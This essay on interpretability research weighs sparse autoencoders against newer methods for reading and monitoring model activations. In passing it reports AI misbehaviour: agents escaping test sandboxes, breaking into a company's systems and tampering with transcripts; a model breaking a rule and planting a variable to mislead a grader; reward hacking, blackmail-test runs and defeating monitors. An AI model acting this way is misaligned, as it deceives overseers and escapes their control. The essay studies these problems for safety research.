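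The selection claim therefore seems right about how researchers measured success and mostly wrong about why they chose the problem. This verdict depends on a few people's memories. The most detailed accounts come from a team that was recommending proxy tasks, and a story of months lost for lack of proxy tasks supports that recommendation. The dates are firmer evidence. DeepMind made its decision about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and by then the team had run a test that SAEs could fail, published the failure and acted on it. A group that cared only about legible progress could have kept improving reconstruction for years.

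### An MRI for AI, or a misguided quest

The month after DeepMind's decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for far more work on interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that could reveal a tendency to lie, a desire for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years. But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might come too late. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei urged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and invited neuroscientists to join it.

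Part of his optimism came from SAEs. He wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may have a billion or more. The 30 million figure seems to count all the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary, most of which were dead. Even if both figures are right, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features.

It is too early to judge a five-to-ten-year bet. Amodei's 2027 goal looks doubtful, since Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that tools for translating activations into text were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But the goal doesn't require a complete list of features, just as doctors can find a tumour on a scan without understanding every cell. Anthropic's new priorities still include finding what is wrong with a model.

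Hendrycks and Hiscott drew nearly the opposite lesson from the events of the same spring. They argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because mechanistic interpretability wrongly assumes, roughly, that researchers can reduce such a complex system to mechanisms people understand. A commenter under DeepMind's December post, who had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an earlier list of research problems, held a similar view. The commenter called the disappointment "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah.

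The claim of no insight was too strong even in May 2025, because Anthropic's researchers had published the Dallas experiment two months earlier. The sceptics had a stronger case that a complete explanation was out of reach. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. But two teams giving up a goal doesn't prove that it is impossible, since they might only have had the wrong tools or too little time.

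### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, answered the pragmatists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than OpenAI. He compares their methods to finding a bug by adding print statements to a program. Each statement reveals a little, but the overall picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

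As evidence of progress, Gao compares an earlier circuit with recent ones. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. OpenAI's recent circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI trained new models to have simple circuits, while the earlier team explained an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

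Gao argues that ambitious work has good feedback too. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanations predict, then check whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. Gao sees a problem with incentives, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one. The selection claim is based on this same pressure, which also affects people who choose the hardest goal.

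His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers could then use what they learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. This resembles the physicists' route from hydrogen to helium, because he can name the next case and say how the first should help with it.

Parameter decomposition is another ambitious approach. agarriga reports that Lee Sharkey's group gave up SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey has since continued this work at Goodfire. The method writes the weights as a sum,

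$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

and looks for components such that any one input needs only a few of them. Ideally, if a network did both arithmetic and French grammar, removing the French components would leave its sums unchanged. An SAE can produce latents that play no part in the model's computation. Here the components have to add up to the weights that do the computing, so the explanation has a closer connection to the mechanism from the start. The split could still be one that nobody understands.

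One reply to Gao questions whether his goal is coherent. A large model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter sees no reason to call the goal ambitious if it only means getting more reliable answers than before. Also, when a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts take over, which makes it hard to show what any part does. The commenter and the DeepMind team both still want ambitious research to continue alongside other work.

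A better reason to continue is that developers who use a simple signal of bad behaviour to correct a model also reward it for hiding the signal. A deeper explanation of the behaviour might let them correct its cause. That advantage would matter most for the models people worry about most, but it is hypothetical until somebody has such an explanation.

One company can pursue both approaches. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* defends the aim of building frontier systems that people can understand. In September 2026, the company also released probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents the probes as a way to monitor models in real time.

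### Where the people would have gone

The number of people involved helps in judging the displacement claim. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts pragmatic interpretability at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers and reverse engineering at 100 to 200. By these estimates, about two to seven times as many people worked on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability.

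Neither figure counts the people working on SAEs. The papers listed under reverse engineering cover many other methods, including parameter decomposition, and Sharkey's name appears under both headings. The DeepMind researchers find it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded. They think most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science, but they aren't sure how many of those people are trying to reverse-engineer a model.

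Even an exact count of person-years wouldn't show what these researchers would otherwise have done. Suppose SAEs took 200 person-years, half of that effort would otherwise have gone to other safety research, and half of that research would have addressed the target problem more directly. The loss would then be 50 person-years. It would be 8 if each share were a fifth, and nobody has measured either share.

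What researchers did after leaving SAEs suggests that at least some had the skills for work closer to the problem, and took it up once SAEs seemed less promising. The DeepMind team planned to study models trained to deceive, models that reason in writing, and what changes between two versions of a model. One researcher who had worked on the early SAE experiments there turned mostly to evaluations and to uses of activations that don't involve explaining the model. Subhash Kantamneni, who had tested SAEs on 113 datasets, is the corresponding author for the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed to translate activations into text. We know much less about the students who entered the field because SAEs were exciting, some of whom might otherwise never have worked on safety.

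However, the better alternatives may not have existed yet. Nanda points out that a year earlier, models showed too little awareness of being tested for a team to study it. Researchers who skipped SAEs in 2023 could not have spent the time on the misbehaviour that Anthropic now investigates, but they could have developed better probes, or planted hidden flaws in models and practised finding them. SAEs plausibly displaced some of this work in the large laboratories during 2024, though probably much less than the size of the field suggests.

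### What was left over

The most tangible result is a set of open tools, such as Gemma Scope, which even sceptics relied on. SAEs also led to unexpected findings. The DeepMind team mentions latents that represent whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with them affected whether the model said it didn't know an answer. This connection is more convincing because the search that found the latents had not involved refusals to answer. The team thought the work contributed more to method than to understanding false answers, since it showed that researchers could use SAEs to find ideas worth testing.

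In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts gives two earlier examples of practical benefits. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find one that set a record. The discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns also led to better model designs. These examples are good evidence that interpretability has been useful, but they don't help justify the spending on SAEs, which played no part in either. Both also made models better at their tasks, not safer.

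The program also trained people. Marks and Dan Mossing, who helped build the text-translation method, had both used SAEs to investigate models. Like an SAE, their method compresses activations and tries to reconstruct them, but the compressed version is a written description instead of a list of latents. Some of their experience with SAEs clearly carried over, though SAEs don't deserve credit for the whole idea.

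Researchers also learned what didn't work, though this probably took more work than necessary. The tests that changed people's minds compared SAE latents with simple classifiers, and newer SAE designs hardly improved the results, so somebody could have run similar tests early in 2024. But a failure then would have persuaded fewer people, because defenders could have said, perhaps correctly, that the SAEs were too small or badly trained. The later failures are stronger evidence because several companies had by then spent a year trying to improve SAEs. We can only guess how much of that year was necessary.

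### Has the lamp moved?

Nanda says his team now chooses projects by starting with everything that might help advanced AI go well. It narrows that down first to what seems essential, then to what suits interpretability researchers, and finally to what they can study on today's models. This is better than streetlighting, which starts with what is easy to study, but the last step still excludes problems that are hard to study now. For instance, the team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but finds this hard to study productively because nobody knows what such models will look like.

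Researchers can also start optimising the score on a proxy task for its own sake. The DeepMind researchers give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score very well and still miss every strategic lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the change of course, treats this as the main risk. The DeepMind team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy could fail, and to replace it when it no longer tracks the North Star.

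This takes constant effort. In the auditing game, one of the team's favourite proxies, the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and some of the successful solutions amounted to searching for them. The training data of a model with a real hidden goal might contain no such documents. Even a flawed proxy like this is closer to the actual worry than reconstruction error was, and its flaws are easier to recognise.

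*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more basic objection that if a field judges its progress both by how well it understands models and by how well it can change them, the second standard will take over because it is easier to measure. That could happen, but a proxy can also test understanding, as when a researcher predicts how a model will respond to a new prompt and then checks.

The strongest objection is that basic science may take a long time to show its value. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Checking every two weeks whether an idea is working could favour the sort of results that kept Bob in his job in Wentworth's story. The DeepMind researchers partly agree, and disagree among themselves about how much basic science the field needs. They answer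 that a project can continue after two weeks if someone consciously decides it should, and that researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work and so already do more of it than its value justifies. In December 2025 this was a reasonable argument for moving one more researcher towards pragmatic work, but it became weaker a year later, when Anthropic's team moved the same way.

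## Does any of this reach the cognition of dangerous models?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated computers where they were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, they were looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Critics who make the target claim, that researchers must understand models capable enough to be dangerous, have usually meant future systems, but some models that can do serious harm now exist.

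Nobody seems to have looked inside this one, though. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, couldn't run the main model and relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR also found that the agents had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Still, the incident is only weak evidence that anyone needed to read activations. OpenAI says its usual monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

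### Four tasks

People who want interpretability to help with dangerous models can mean four different things. The least demanding is detecting a kind of deception that somebody has already described. Researchers can collect examples and train a linear probe on them, as Goodfire did for reward hacking. The main risk is that the examples differ from real cases.

Researchers looking for problems that nobody anticipated need a method that suggests ideas, and it can be wrong fairly often as long as somebody checks. A method for distinguishing what a model believes from what it thinks people want to hear is harder to test, because labelled examples may not separate the two. Marks sees most of interpretability's value in cases like this second one, and only about 35% in finding problems nobody anticipated.

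The remaining task is to show that nothing dangerous is present. A search that finds nothing shows this only if researchers know that the search would have found something dangerous had it been there.

### Proving a negative

Enumerative safety was a plan to rule out hidden goals by making a complete list of a model's features. Suppose one in ten models has a hidden goal, and a search finds it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 10% to about 5%. A search that works 99% of the time would lower it to about 0.1%. Researchers can estimate how often a search finds goals they planted themselves, but not how often it finds goals nobody has thought of, which the complete list was meant to catch.

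SAEs fall short of this because a latent can be missing, or fail to fire, without any sign in the list. The features that SAEs miss tend to be rare, and a plan to deceive a model's overseers is presumably rare in the ordinary text that researchers train SAEs on.

Reconstruction error is a separate obstacle. It measures how much of an activation the latents leave out, but not what that missing part represents. An SAE that reproduces 90% of the variation could capture everything about grammar and omit a hidden goal. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers could not show that deception plays no part in a circuit without an accurate account of how the features affect each other.

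Looking inside a model can at least show that something claimed to be absent is still there. Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had retrained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped show how they hide it. Someone who looked only at the models' lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

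### Is partial interpretability worth having?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which reviews supporters' accounts of how interpretability research is supposed to reduce the risk from AI. He argued that looking for dangerous features is a badly posed problem, because a feature isn't good or bad in itself. A neuron that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that screens luggage. Danger can also come from a combination of harmless parts, so no single feature would look wrong.

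Segerie thought that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach, and that prevention was more promising, for instance by building systems whose reasoning people can read. The July break-in fits this view fairly well, since the monitor that OpenAI says would have caught it reads text. But text monitors get weaker as models do more without writing it down. His objection to lists also matters much less if researchers treat a suspicious feature as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

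Neel Nanda accepted much of the pessimism two years later. His reasons in his 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, included the errors of SAEs and the difficulty of proving a negative. He didn't think any other method would be reliable either, so he wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

How much a second monitor adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 20% of dangerous plans, and one that reads activations misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of the plans get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, it adds nothing, however well it does on its own. This is a good argument for reading activations, because such a monitor has a chance of working when the text is uninformative, but it supports linear probes as much as sparse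 autoencoders.

Marks expects even vague interpretability to be useful already, and doubts that an exhaustive and highly accurate version would make much more possible. This seems right for three of the tasks, since a rough clue can be enough to detect, suggest or distinguish something. It is wrong for proving a negative, because finding 99% of all hidden goals is worth a lot but finding half is worth very little. Marks never relied on that task, but people who valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety did, so they can't use his argument to defend their plan.

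### Testing a model that suspects a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic's researchers steered it to suppress its awareness of being tested. This steering is a good example of approximate interpretability. It used a direction that anyone with access to the model's activations can compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers compute such a direction for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They give the model a prompt stating that it is being tested and a matched prompt without that statement, then subtract one set of activations from the other.

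This simple contrast worked better than more complex methods, including directions from an SAE. Nanda used the result to argue that interpretability researchers should choose tasks with a measurable connection to safety, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also uses it as its motivating example. Few concepts are more important to control during a safety test, because the test means little if the model behaves well only when it notices it is being tested. But researchers knew the concept in advance, so this was again the kind of task on which SAEs have done worst.

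### Describing an activation in words

Researchers use a contrast direction to test for something they have already thought of. Activation verbalizers, which describe activations in plain text, can in principle reveal things researchers didn't ask about. But most early verbalizers needed questions. Researchers trained them on activations whose content they knew, for example from an instruction in the prompt, and then asked something like whether the model thought it was in a test. A question can suggest its own answer, and its wording can also affect the results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers this way, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%.

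Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor labels. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the copy, reads *z* and tries to recover *h*. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

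$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim\mathrm{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. After this, the models could reproduce 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and the main training raised that to 60–80%. To check the descriptions for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions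 got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. They point out that it is hard to imagine which question to a verbalizer would have led to that idea. The method succeeded in finding a problem nobody anticipated, though the problem was not dangerous.

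In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 as if the tool had agreed. The descriptions referred to deception only at the reported answer, not at the tokens before it. The team concluded that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and noticed the discrepancy, rather than planning to deceive. With Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions suggested that the model did intend to deceive. It was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a variable stating that it hadn't. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions described the variable as a way to mislead one.

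### Checking a thought that nobody can observe

Nobody can compare these descriptions with what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed when the belief should have. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The count rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered against it. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, the count fell or stayed the same.

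On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It also found awareness in two of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. These percentages don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. In a blackmail test, the descriptions missed suspicions the model had openly stated, because few of the 50 tokens used came from the relevant passage.

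The team also returned to the model with a hidden objective from the auditing game. That model had learned from invented documents that reward models, the systems that score its answers in training, share certain biases. An AI agent had to discover this root cause and the odd habits that followed from it. Agents that could use the NLA and talk to the model sometimes succeeded, although they couldn't see the documents and the NLA's training text didn't include them. An SAE trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help under any conditions. It had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

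This is close to Casper's test 7, which asked for a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain. The SAE's failure is evidence for the transfer claim, though from only one SAE and one model. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the flawed model and already contained the relevant knowledge. The advantage is fair, since a developer could copy a real suspect model in the same way. A bigger weakness is that the result depends on the layer. An NLA trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose.

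The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than ones that appeared only once. However, the researchers could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading, so they don't know if the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety.

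### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a method that needs much less computation. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A small change to the activation *h* at layer *ℓ* and token *t* changes the activations in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

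$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. The averaging is essential because the Jacobian on a single prompt would mix up a concept with whatever the model is doing with it there.

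Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, illustrates the idea with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any steps, but it presumably has to represent "spider" internally first, and the lens is a way to look for that word.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such words affect a model's output. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a sport it had thought of, "Soccer" scored highly in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model output "Rugby". They also split the direction for each of many concepts into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size to the remainder.

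That result is a problem for enumerative safety because it means a small part of an activation can contain most of what determines a model's answer. An SAE that fails to reproduce a tenth of the variation could miss that part, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the omission.

The lens has also confirmed the finding about Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. In the blackmail test, Claude learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While Claude was reading the emails, the lens showed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake" from the activations. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, or about 7%. In most runs Claude still refused on ethical grounds, so suspecting a test was only one reason for its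 good behaviour.

Readings from deliberately flawed models are more ambiguous. In the model from the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and they never did in a version without the hidden objective. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in response to innocent requests for code. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deceptive intent. But many of these words already appeared when the model had trained only on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they could reflect the subject of its training rather than any intent to deceive.

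The lens also has limits that more data won't remove. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so "user", "lie" and "believe" could mean that the user is lying or that the model plans to lie to the user. Some readings make no sense. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of October 2026 attributes part of this to token positions that corrupt the average. In the same update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey present an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters with poor readings.

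A more worrying limit is that models do routine work without using these directions. Claude picked an adjective where the grammar required one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misaligned behaviour could become just as automatic with enough practice.

Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, finds the main claims convincing. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he expects the lens to have limited but real uses, such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour during audits. Anthropic says his commentary also replicates some of the findings on an open model.

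### Where the new tools came from

According to the papers, the earlier program contributed to these tools, but defenders of SAEs would greatly overstate its role if they argued that the tools exist only because of it. Contrast steering doesn't depend on SAEs at all, since it requires only a subtraction.

The NLA draws on the SAE's basic plan of compressing and reconstructing activations, and on earlier attempts to make language models describe activations or turn text into activations. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, had independently proposed a similar design in 2023, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. SAEs mattered more for checking the results. An attribution graph built from latents supported the account of the rigged tool, and the team compared many other descriptions with latents and mostly found strong agreement. The team also used earlier work,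 which had located a feature for bias in reward models, to choose where in the model to train the NLA for its audit. In its summary of the method, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

The Jacobian lens comes from a different line of work. The logit lens applies a model's last step directly to an earlier layer, as if $J_\ell$ changed nothing. A later version, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer. The idea of averaging Jacobians comes from work by Hernandez and colleagues on how models represent relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Gurnee and colleagues also credit Elhage and colleagues, who noted in their 2021 work on small transformers that attention is linear if its pattern stays fixed.

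Gurnee and colleagues use the idea of superposition to define which activations belong to the lens. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of lens directions. They choose a sum with few terms, usually no more than 25, which is sparse coding with a dictionary that needs no training. Hugging Face's *J-Space* draws the same connection to superposition. But researchers can read the highest-scoring words without this step, and the logit lens already captures much of the same structure. The toy models therefore helped more with describing what the lens finds than with building the lens.

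### Monitors for the next model

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't yet trust them as a primary line of defence. The computation required is one reason NLAs in particular can't be run on everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find them impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. If the 1,300 transcripts from the July break-in had 10,000 tokens each, describing every token once would take about 6.5 billion tokens of text, which somebody would then have to search. SAEs and linear probes need far less computation, so they might still do the first round of sorting.

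METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how far the field is from being able to rule out misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited abilities gets weaker with each new model, and the evidence from NLAs and the Jacobian lens could not yet replace it.

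Britain's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Models may also learn to defeat monitors that developers train them against.

Even the best results therefore do not fully refute the target claim. A model from 2026 is a much better stand-in for a dangerous model than a toy network is, and sometimes it is the dangerous model itself, but it is still a stand-in for later models. Researchers gave the audited model its goal through documents they wrote in English, which may be why a method that produces English could find it. A goal that develops during ordinary training might have no simple description in English.

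Both new tools depend on concepts that a model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a possible example of a concept that a model can't describe, a planted trigger for bad behaviour that other methods can detect in the model's activations. An SAE doesn't need the model to have a word for what it finds, which is a reason to keep developing such methods. But the SAE in the auditing experiment failed to find an idea that did have a name.
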